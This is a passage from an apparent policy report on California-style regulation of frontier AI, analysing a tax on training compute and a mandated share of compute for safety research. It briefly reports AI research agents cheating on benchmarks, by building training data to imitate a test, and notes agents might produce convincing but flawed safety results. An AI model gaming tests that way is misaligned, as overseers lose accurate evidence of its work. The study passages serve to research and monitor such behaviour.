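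*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) finds that the same rule holds for a single jurisdiction, such as a state, that acts alone, even if the harm crosses borders. But the finding assumes that surprises in different places are independent. AI training doesn't fit that assumption, because a discovery that makes training more profitable in California makes it more profitable in Texas at the same time.

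Bornstein and Bedi's alternative is a cap with trading. The government issues allowances that add up to the cap, and companies that need fewer sell them to companies that need more. This works well for a pollutant such as carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. Training may be different, because trading could concentrate the allowed compute in one large run. If a state divided allowances for 10²⁷ FLOP equally among five developers, each could do a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With trading, one of them could buy the rest and do a single run five times larger. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an economics paper that extends Weitzman's comparison, finds that fixed allowances can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Five small runs would be a poor substitute for one large run if the danger comes from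 the largest model.

### The tax on one run

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be large but not extraordinary. Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January 2026 that the most advanced models were approaching 10²⁷. Under the model statute the developer would owe:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ × $1 = $500 million.

If the reference campus has the chips Epoch AI forecast for Colossus 2, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s, and achieves 40% of their peak, it would finish the run in a little over ten days. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for the campus, the run would cost about $240 million, or 48 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the tax would triple that cost. A developer renting chips at an illustrative $2 an hour for each H100 would pay about $690 million for the computing, and the tax would add 72%. Neither cost estimate includes staff or earlier experiments.

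How much the tax would reduce training depends on how sensitive the developer is to price, and there is little evidence on this. Economists measure this sensitivity by elasticity, which is roughly the percentage fall in use when the price rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 describes a developer that trains as much as a fixed budget allows, while 0.3 describes one that finds most of the extra money because it is determined to keep up with its rivals.

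| | Elasticity of 0.3 | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run after the tax | 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Fall in compute | 29% | 68% |
| Tax paid | $357 million | $162 million |

Like the token tax, a tax on training compute can either greatly reduce the amount of compute used or raise a lot of revenue, but not both. Gordon and Patel find this conflict in every tax aimed specifically at AI (*AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*).

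The second column is too simple because the tax in the model statute jumps at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer owes nothing on a run just below that threshold, but $100 million on a run just above it, for computing that costs $48 million. A developer with a fixed budget of $240 million would probably stop at the threshold and keep $192 million, since spending the rest would buy only another 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at more than six times the normal price. Faivre and Cen warn that compute thresholds encourage companies to restructure to avoid them. Exempting the first 10²⁶ FLOP of every run would remove the jump and reduce the bill in the example to $400 million. The state might prefer to keep the jump, though, if it mainly wants developers to stay below the threshold.

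All of this assumes that the developer stays. A tax on training is easier to avoid than the taxes on electricity and servers, because the developer doesn't have to move a data centre. If California taxed training, a company with campuses in California and Texas could move its training to Texas and serve its customers from California, and its total compute would be the same as before. Even a developer with a single campus might train elsewhere for one run. Renting chips for $690 million is cheaper than paying $240 million for its own and $500 million in tax, and the developer could rent out its own chips in the meantime.

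A state could instead tax the training compute behind every model sold to its residents, in proportion to the state's share of the developer's sales. If California accounted for a tenth of sales, the developer would owe the state $50 million for the run in the example, wherever it took place. Apportioning the tax should help it pass the Supreme Court's test for state taxes. But California would have to audit chips in Texas, and the developer would owe nothing for a model it used only internally.

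### Counting the operations

A tax on training compute would have to rely on estimates, because no meter on a data centre counts FLOP. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes two ways to estimate them, one based on the model and its data and the other on the hardware and how long it ran.

In the first method, the main quantities are the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens it trains on. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. The total is therefore about:

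6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 83 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, uses the same rule but notes that the multiplier usually falls between 5 and 8, so the tax on this model could be anywhere from $417 million to $667 million. The statute would also have to specify which parameters count, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in China in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so counting them all would make the tax 18 times too high.

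The second method multiplies four numbers:

chips × seconds × peak operations a second × utilisation.

Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the training achieves, was 40% in the example. At 30% the same chips would perform 3.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, and at 50% they would perform 6.25 × 10²⁶, so a developer could save a quarter of a billion dollars by persuading an auditor that utilisation was 30% rather than 50%. The peak is also ambiguous. Bornstein and Bedi give the H100 a maximum of about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, while the usual figure for AI training is about 10¹⁵. The lower figure appears to leave out the circuits that perform most AI calculations. The chip is also about twice as fast when it works with less precise numbers, so the statute must specify whether a less precise operation counts as much as a more precise one.

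A simpler tax would charge for chip-hours at the chips' rated peak, regardless of utilisation. At 40 cents per 10¹⁸ possible operations, the developer would still owe $500 million for the run in the example. The auditor would need to know only which chips ran and for how long. Developers that use their chips well would pay less for each useful operation, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for a tax that is harder to evade.

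Developers know roughly how much compute they use but tend not to disclose it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) found that most well-known commercial models had no published compute figure, so outsiders relied on third-party estimates. Reporting compute on a confidential tax return would be less of a problem for developers, but the state would still need independent evidence to check the return against.

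Irwin and colleagues think cloud companies could provide the check. These companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether the work is training or inference. The paper proposes three stages of audit for a token tax, which could easily be adapted to a training tax. The agency would first compare the developer's return with the cloud company's records. If the two didn't match, it would charge a standard amount based on typical use, much as Norway has taxed oil companies on a standard price instead of the one they report. It would demand access to the developer's own systems only as a last resort. For training, the standard amount could assume a utilisation of 50%. A developer that really achieved 35% would then be overcharged, so it would have a good reason to show the agency its records.

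This system is weakest where the developer owns the data centre, as Meta, Google and xAI often do. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to the combined company, but then no independent party would keep the records. Electricity bills could help the agency check the developer's reports. The ten-day run on the reference campus would use about 200,000 megawatt-hours, and a developer that reported only a fifth of the computing would have to explain what the rest of the power was for. It could plausibly say it was serving customers, so the agency would also need sales records.

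In the longer run, auditors might get the evidence from the chips themselves. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can confirm what software is running without revealing the data. Irwin and colleagues list using these environments for tax audits as a subject for research, along with an international register of advanced chips. A state that passed the statute now would have to rely on ordinary records and the threat of penalties.

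Albrecht asks whether a compute tax would also apply to a laptop or a video-game graphics chip. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP it wouldn't, because a computer that performs 10¹³ operations a second would take more than 300,000 years to reach that total. His objection applies much better to a general tax on compute than to a tax on the largest training runs.

### Split runs, borrowed models and abandoned experiments

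Developers can divide a training run between sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. If the threshold counted only the operations in one state, a developer could spread 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP evenly over six states, stay below 10²⁶ in each and owe nothing. The model statute prevents this by counting the whole run towards the threshold but taxing only the part done in the state. A developer that did 80% of that run in California would owe California $400 million. If every state passed the same law, no two states would tax the same operation.

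Reinforcement learning used to account for little of a model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) said that fine-tuning took so little compute that including it would hardly change the total, although it mentioned a small robotics model that used twice as much for fine-tuning as for its original training. Developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, so a statute that left it out would exempt a growing share of training compute. Under such a statute, a developer could use 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the original training and the same again for reinforcement learning, and avoid a tax of $180 million.

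Reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from serving customers, so a workable rule would count the computing behind any output as training if the developer later uses that output to adjust a model. But a developer may decide to train on its customers' conversations only months after producing them, and it would then owe tax on computing it had already reported as inference.

The same rule would cover synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it. If a trillion-parameter model wrote all 83 trillion tokens for the run in the example, this would add about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $167 million in tax. If the developer kept only one token in four, writing the data would take more compute than training on it.

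Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may need only 10²⁵ FLOP to train, yet perform nearly as well as a model that needed fifty times as much. *Keep the Future Human* would count the training of both models towards the small model's total. That is sensible for a cap, but a tax on the total could charge for the same operations twice. The state should therefore use the combined figure for the threshold and tax only the new computing, for a tax of $10 million in this example. The rule also fails if the two models belong to different companies, because the company training the small model may not know how its rival trained the large one.

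Counting the original model's training would also create a problem for ordinary users. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cross the threshold as soon as it began. Faivre and Cen worry that a tax on any form of training would discourage companies from adapting models to their own needs. Exempting anyone who adds less than 10²⁴ FLOP, on which the tax would be at most $1 million, would protect nearly all ordinary users.

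Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A tax only on models that reach the market would exempt most of this compute, including any used to train powerful models that a developer keeps for itself. A tax on everything a developer trains in a year would cover failed runs, and developers would gain nothing by splitting one run into several. But it would also tax experiments that make models safer unless the legislature exempted them, and every developer would then claim that its experiments were safety research. An annual total is probably still the better choice for a state that wants to slow development. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a reference campus that trained all year would owe about $17.7 billion, twice what it costs to run, so the rate would have to be much lower to keep developers in the state.

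### How better algorithms erode the tax

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Epoch AI estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly threefold a year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the rate at about fourfold a year. Neither estimate covers models released in 2026.

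The following table shows the tax on a model as capable as the one in the example, assuming a threefold improvement each year. It gives the tax first with the rate and threshold fixed, then with both indexed so that the threshold falls by two-thirds each year and the rate triples.

| Years after the law takes effect | FLOP needed | Tax with fixed terms | Tax with indexed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
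| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | $167 million | $500 million |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | None | $500 million |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | None | $500 million |

With fixed terms, anyone could train this model tax-free within two years. Indexing would in theory prevent that, but after three years the threshold would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a training run that costs less than $2 million at today's prices would incur a $100 million tax. Universities and small companies would have to pay it. If a capability is dangerous enough to justify such a tax, the state should regulate the capability directly.

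The tax on the largest runs, by contrast, would rise if they kept growing. *Training Compute Thresholds* reported that the compute used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer that did a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year would do one of 3.2 × 10²⁸ in three years and owe $32 billion at the original rate. Cheaper chips would also make the tax larger relative to the cost of the run, whereas they weaken a tax on electricity or servers. A fixed rate therefore does less over time to restrain developers from reaching a given level of ability, but it continues to restrain the companies at the frontier.

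The state has to decide what it wants to tax before it can index the threshold. The threshold must fall every year if the tax is to keep covering a given capability, but rise if it is to cover only the leading developers. A comment on *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum to tax training data, suggests the second approach. It would tax any new model with at least 30% as many parameters as the best existing one, in proportion to how far the model exceeds that level. The same formula would work with FLOP if the state knew how much compute the leading model had used. However, the threshold would rise with the industry, no matter how dangerous the models became.

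The tax might speed up the erosion of its own base by rewarding developers for using less compute. Irwin and colleagues object that if a developer halves the operations needed for a task, a FLOP tax also halves, although the economic effect is the same. Bornstein and Bedi welcome this kind of incentive, arguing that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, which let it match leading models at a fraction of the cost. Such gains would help a state worried about electricity use, but they could backfire on one trying to slow frontier AI, since a more efficient method soon spreads to developers in other states, who can use it without paying the tax.

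### Who would gain

The threshold spares small developers, at least while it stays at 10²⁶ FLOP. The companies most at risk are those just below the largest. An established developer can keep selling models it trained before the tax, but a newcomer has to pay $500 million before it has a comparable product, and will find that harder to borrow than Google would. Faivre and Cen also expect the largest companies to lobby for exemptions and credits that suit them. Tradable allowances could favour those companies even more. Many emissions schemes give out allowances in proportion to past pollution, and doing the same for compute would reward the companies that have trained the most.

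thezvi prefers a tax on training to one on use because it points developers towards smaller models, whereas a flat charge on use favours large ones. He also thinks it would be easier to enforce. There are few large training runs, and if a company is selling a powerful model the authorities can ask whether it paid. This is convincing for a national tax. A state has the same advantage only if it taxes models sold to its residents, because otherwise the developer can answer that it trained the model somewhere else.

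The revenue would be modest and unreliable. The economist Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that such a tax "would raise a little bit of money", in a remark that Albrecht quotes. If developers carried out six runs a year in the state like the one in the example, the tax would raise between about $1 billion and $2.1 billion, depending on the elasticity. If three of those runs moved to Texas, the revenue would halve.

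A legislature that had promised the money to schools would then want the training runs back. It could lower the rate or offer developers a faster permit, and either would defeat the purpose of the tax. The risk is smaller if the money pays for something the state needs less of when training declines. California did this with tobacco in 2016, when voters raised the cigarette tax and put part of the proceeds into teaching schoolchildren not to smoke. A compute tax could similarly pay for supervising frontier developers, which costs less when they train less.

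That suggests a much lower rate. Faivre and Cen describe training compute as a possible base for a charge that funds oversight, and such a charge doesn't have to match the harm. At one cent per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the developer in the example would owe $5 million, or 2% of the run's cost on the reference campus. Few developers would move a run to avoid that. The tax wouldn't slow them down either, but it would fund a staff of auditors and give the state verified records of who was training what within its borders.

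## A duty to spend part of a developer's compute on safety research

A state could require each frontier developer to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research, rather than tax training compute and rely on the legislature to spend the revenue on that research. OpenAI once made a similar voluntary commitment, and the outcome shows how precise a statute would have to be.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

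In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to 20%.

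It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short, because nobody had agreed how to calculate the share. "Secured" could mean only the chips already running or also those on order. A fifth of the compute over four years could mean a fifth of the chips throughout that period, or a fixed amount of computing that OpenAI could put off until the last year. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done outside the Superalignment team toward the share.

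The promise would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company bought more, because it was fixed at a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, for example, the promised amount would be 2.5% of the total after three years.

### Present spending and proposals for a minimum

Later in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers estimated in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that they called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their proposal is broader than a compute requirement for safety research, because budgets also pay for staff and "ethical use" covers more than the control of advanced models.

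Developers still disclose little about what they spend. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure it from outside by using a language model to classify each company's research by title. According to the analysis, Google DeepMind should not be compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, because an entry in DeepMind's index of papers is not equivalent to a post on another company's front page.

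In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute. Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research compute to safety in one week of July, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* in The Business Times. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally. But the figures cover a single week, and a large training run that week would have changed them.

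Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale allows a rough dollar estimate. Gan reports that the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. At most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving paying customers, according to Gan. If the other 73% all went to research, 6% of that would be about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. The real figure is probably lower, because the 73% includes free users and internal use.

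None of the three state laws on frontier developers requires them to spend part of their compute on safety research. Gan points out that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 does not specify an amount of compute for it.

The most detailed proposal for a minimum is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. It would require developers to spend perhaps 5% of their compute on safety research at first and 25% later, and to publish the results. They would also have to reserve at least about 70% for outside customers, leaving little for building stronger models. The group developed these ideas in about a week and calls them tentative. It designed them for the federal government but thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of them.

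IFP, an innovation think tank, prefers a conditional approach. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Once a developer crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move compute and staff from that work to safety research or to new uses of existing models. This avoids burdening developers before there is a clear danger, but the government would have to set the thresholds correctly and notice when a developer crossed one.

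### A model rule

The following rule is hypothetical. It borrows the idea of compulsory publication from the AI Futures Project and uses a share of 10%.

1. The rule applies to every large frontier developer, as SB 53 defines the term, together with its affiliates.
2. Each year the developer must spend at least 10% of its AI compute on qualifying safety research. AI compute means all the chip-hours it uses to develop or run general-purpose models, on its own chips or rented ones, weighted by the chips' rated speed.
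3. At least a fifth of the year's minimum must fall in each quarter. The developer can carry any excess into the next year.
4. Research qualifies if its main purpose is to learn how a model could cause serious harm or how to prevent that. The developer must register the purpose in advance and publish the results and code within six months, leaving out only details that the auditor agrees are dangerous or reveal the design of its models.
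5. Routine work needed to release or run a product does not qualify.
6. An auditor, appointed by the state and paid by the developer, checks the accounts and a random sample of the research.
7. A developer that falls short pays one and a half times the cost of the missing compute into a fund for independent safety research.

The first clause names the developer because a permit for a data centre may bind only a property company. The second sets the requirement as a share of total compute because a share of research compute would be easier to manipulate. A developer could shrink its research total by classifying experiments as customer service, and the auditor would have to check two doubtful numbers instead of one.

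The quarterly minimum stops a developer from postponing all its safety research until after it releases the year's main model. The penalty has to exceed the cost of complying, or developers will pay it instead. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, less than the cost of two days of the research the rule would require on the reference campus.

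### Four hard cases

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. It clearly belongs in the definition of safety research because it could show that a model is hiding something. It could also help the developer build a cheaper model by showing which parts contribute little to the output. The model rule still counts this research because competitors would see the same results.

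Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, is harder to classify. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI safer, but it then became one of the main techniques for turning language models into chatbots that people would pay for. An experiment that compares two ways to train a model to be honest qualifies under the model rule, but training the version that goes on sale does not, even though the code for the two may be almost identical.

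Before releasing a model, developers usually ask people or other models to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. They would do most of this without a new law, so counting it would let them meet much of the minimum without learning anything new. The model rule therefore excludes routine tests but counts work on new kinds of attack. A developer that discovers a new attack may be unable to publish it safely, so the fourth clause lets the auditor approve omissions.

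Monitoring deployed models may prevent more harm than any of this research. Anthropic screens every action by the roughly 30,000 AI agents on its main internal platform before it is carried out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000, according to The Business Times. But monitoring takes more compute as use grows, so a busy developer could meet its 10% requirement with monitoring alone. If the rule excluded monitoring, a developer might do less of it to free compute for research that counts. A state that adopted the model rule should therefore set a separate standard for monitoring.

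A state that rewarded results to avoid these judgements would have difficulty measuring safety progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary ability tests into one capability score. They then compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Many of the safety scores closely followed the capability score, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A developer could improve its score on such a test just by building a more capable model, and then present the improvement as safety progress.

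Research on truthfulness may still be worthwhile despite the study's results, because a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability, and a correlation across many models is weak evidence of how a particular method works. Better tests can also separate safety properties from capability. The MASK benchmark, a second project Ren led in 2025, compares a model's statements with what it appears to believe, and it found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A state could use tests like this to check particular claims, but it would still need a definition of safety research that covers problems nobody can yet measure.

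### Whether compute is what safety research lacks

A minimum share of compute for safety research helps only if researchers can turn the extra compute into knowledge. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers the best evidence that they can. The study, partly from Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could find fixes for ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs.

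Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours in total. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

Each score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve results on every benchmark. The program also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

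The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, the agents beat the best human method in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

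The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also found and excluded cheating, such as training data built to imitate a benchmark, in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

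A more basic limit is that all ten faults already had good tests. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so somebody has to build several sound tests before the compute is useful. An earlier Anthropic experiment also had the advantage of a clear score. Nine agents used about $18,000 of compute to close 97% of a performance gap in a safety problem, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

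*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why success on such problems may not carry over to harder ones. Much safety research requires judgements that are hard to check, such as whether the available evidence shows that a new model is safe. Even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, they could produce convincing results that contain a serious error neither people nor other agents notice. More compute would then produce more false confidence, and the research could be worse than none if it led a developer to release a dangerous model.

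People who can recognise such errors are scarce. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. When Leike left OpenAI, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) later listed eight more researchers who had left. One of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, is now at Anthropic and co-wrote the automated-researchers study. A compute requirement for every developer might increase competition for such researchers without increasing their number.

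OpenAI says that outside researchers often find it difficult to study frontier models using large amounts of compute. It has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research. This grant is less than 1% of the annual cost of running a tenth of the reference campus.

Independence matters because developers choose research topics that suit them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found nine papers on safety evaluations but none on multi-agent safety, the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The model rule would probably increase spending on the topics that companies already favour. The AI Futures Project would let developers meet the minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. A state could go further by reserving a quarter of the 10% for outside researchers and giving them access to the developer's models. That would make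 the research more independent, though the outside groups would still need enough trained people to use the compute.

### What happened when other laws required spending

Since 2014, India has required companies above certain thresholds for size or profit to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility, such as schools or health programmes. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that companies that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, but those that had been spending more reduced it.

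The same could happen with safety research. A developer that already uses 14% of its compute for it might take a 10% minimum as evidence that 10% is enough, especially if its competitors use no more than that. Total compute for safety research could still rise if most developers start well below the minimum, as Anthropic's figures suggest. Letting developers carry an excess forward also gives them less reason to stop at exactly 10%.

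At first, an Indian company could spend less than required if it explained why. Since 2021 it has had to transfer unspent money to specified funds or accounts, and it can face a penalty if it doesn't. The rules also exclude activities in the normal course of a company's business, so a drug company can't ordinarily count its own product research. The fifth clause of the model rule serves the same purpose as this exclusion.

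The medical loss ratio rule for American health insurers is a closer equivalent, because it governs how they spend a share of their revenue. Since 2011, insurers have had to spend at least 80% of premiums, or 85% for large employers' plans, on medical care and improving its quality. If they fall short, they must refund the difference to customers. Supporters hoped the rule would lead insurers to cut overheads and profits and charge less.

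In *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019), Cicala, Lieber and Marone found that insurers below the minimum ratio of medical claims to premiums mostly met it by paying more in claims, and that premiums did not fall. An insurer can raise its ratio by paying a hospital more for the same operation, which makes no patient healthier. A developer could likewise meet a compute requirement by repeating experiments or running them on larger models than necessary. If its safety team learned to do the same work with half the compute, it would still have to find a use for the rest.

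The insurers' rule also led to disputes over which spending counted. In 2022 the federal government tightened its definition of quality improvement after finding that some insurers had included overheads such as office space and marketing. A state would have more trouble classifying spending on AI research, because a single experiment can include both real safety work and work that may not qualify.

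### Relabelling and audits

The easiest way to meet the minimum would be to relabel existing work as safety research. Suppose a developer spends 4% of its compute purely on safety and 12% on projects that serve both safety and capability. Under Anthropic's cautious method, it would report 4%. If it also counted the mixed projects, it would report 16% and meet the 10% minimum without changing any of its research.

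The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects probably involve both. It proposes requiring developers to publish the research. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then pay the whole cost of the computing but share the benefit with all its competitors. The auditor could focus on checking whether the company had published everything, which is much easier than judging its motives.

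A developer that has to publish its safety research might avoid using its best models or current code in experiments, to keep their details from rivals, and the research would then be less relevant to the systems people use. Any capability discoveries that became public could also speed up every other developer. The proposal therefore starts with a low share of compute, 5%, to be raised only if the work produces safety knowledge without too much capability progress.

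An audit could catch some of the relabelling that publication doesn't prevent. In the automated-researchers study, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began. The system locked the paper so the agent couldn't change it after seeing the results, and a second AI model compared the paper with the code. A developer could do the same for safety projects, with the auditor holding the locked descriptions. The auditor could also check whether data or model weights from a "safety" project later went into a product, and which projects had changed their label since the law passed.

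Random samples would keep auditing manageable, but the auditor's skill at recognising false claims would matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose a fifth of the compute that a developer claims as safety research is used for something else. If the auditor draws 200 jobs, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen, it should draw about 40 mislabelled ones, give or take 11. That is enough to establish a violation if the auditor can recognise them. If it recognises only one in four, it will find about ten and conclude that just 5% of the claim is false.

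Developers would have to keep better records first. According to Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute as one pool "rather than by individual workload", and its 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels. The cloud records that could support a training tax wouldn't show the purpose of an experiment. A state with yearly safety audits, as Illinois will have, could extend those audits to compute records.

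### Ten per cent of the reference campus

A tenth of the reference campus is 100 megawatts of server capacity. Allowing for cooling and average use, it would draw 80 megawatts, or about 700,000 megawatt-hours a year. The whole campus costs $8.5 billion a year, so the research share would cost $850 million, of which only about $59 million is for electricity.

By comparison, safety research would get 3% of the campus's compute at present rates. This assumes that half of the compute goes to research, close to the Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2025 that Gan cites, and that 6% of that half goes to safety, as at Anthropic.

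| | Share of the campus | Server capacity | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present spending, at 6% of research compute | 3% | 30 MW | $255 million |
| Minimum of 10% of research compute | 5% | 50 MW | $425 million |
| Minimum of 10% of all compute | 10% | 100 MW | $850 million |

The model rule would therefore more than triple safety research on the campus, at an extra cost of $595 million a year. A developer that ignored the rule and stayed at 3% would owe about $893 million. The state would receive none of the $850 million, but the money would pay for research directly, without an annual vote on how to spend it.

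At the chip efficiency assumed in the training-tax example, a tenth of the campus would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations a year, enough for three and a half training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations each. Alternatively, $850 million would run about 24,000 automated researchers all year at $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of the chips on which they train models. At the pace of Chen and colleagues' experiment, these researchers would produce about 15,000 new methods an hour. Human staff could check only a tiny fraction of them, so a developer would do better to spend much of the compute on larger experiments and on testing the results it already had.

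### Who would give up the compute

A developer can take the extra compute for safety research from its customers or from its work on stronger models. Gan compares these options in a mathematical model of one developer over 18 months. At the start, AI can fully automate software engineering, and by the end it outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything. The developer initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The model assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if nothing changes. That figure comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, so the results do not estimate the actual risk.

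Gan also assumes that extra safety compute has diminishing returns. If s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety, the speed at which researchers learn, relative to the speed at 5%, is:

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5).

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the developer learns from studying the models it has deployed. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about 21%. In the model, giving safety research a constant 14.8% of compute, taken from customers, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending more of that compute early reduces it to 51% for the same loss to customers, because early discoveries protect against everything that comes later. A fixed yearly percentage misses part of this benefit, which is a reason to let developers who exceed the requirement in one year count the excess towards later years.

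Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on how much each already has. With Gan's other assumptions, taking it from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers if capability research uses more than 64% of the total. Anthropic could be above or below that level, because the 73% of its compute spending that didn't go on paying customers includes the compute used by free users. At OpenAI, where about half goes to research, the answer depends partly on whether customers could use the compute that research would free up at the end of the period.

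The choice also determines whether the duty slows frontier AI. If customers give up the compute, capability research continues at the same speed. If research gives it up, the number of months until the end of the period is:

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ x)),

where x is the percentage of compute left for capability research. Taking the five extra points for a 10% minimum from research reduces x from 50 to 45 and delays the end by about 18 days. The model rule lets the developer choose, and a company racing its competitors would probably take the compute from its customers.

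The AI Futures Project's two minimums would slow AI development far more, because reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety leaves only 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% spent on capability research. Together these make x equal to 10 in Gan's formula, which gives a delay of about ten months. A state that wants both safety knowledge and slower development would therefore need to limit capability research directly as well as set a minimum for safety.

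## A duty to do the safety research inside the state

A requirement to devote a minimum share of compute to safety research would let developers do that research anywhere. A legislature may want it done in the state, because local jobs are easier to defend to voters than papers anyone can read. No American state appears to require this of AI developers, and the closest working precedent is in Brazil's oil industry.

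### What a state gains from having the research nearby

Published safety research is as useful in Ohio as in California, so requiring it to be done in a particular state does not directly add to safety knowledge. Jobs are also a weak reason for the requirement, because even a large safety team of 200 researchers would provide far fewer jobs than the factories states usually compete for.

A better reason to require in-state research is that it would build expertise California needs. In November 2026 a panel of experts that Newsom convened recommended that the state license AI auditors, set safety standards and take the power to shut down dangerous systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could do none of this well without staff who understand frontier models, and it can hire them more easily if they already live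 in California. Research at public universities would also train students who might later work for an agency or an auditor.

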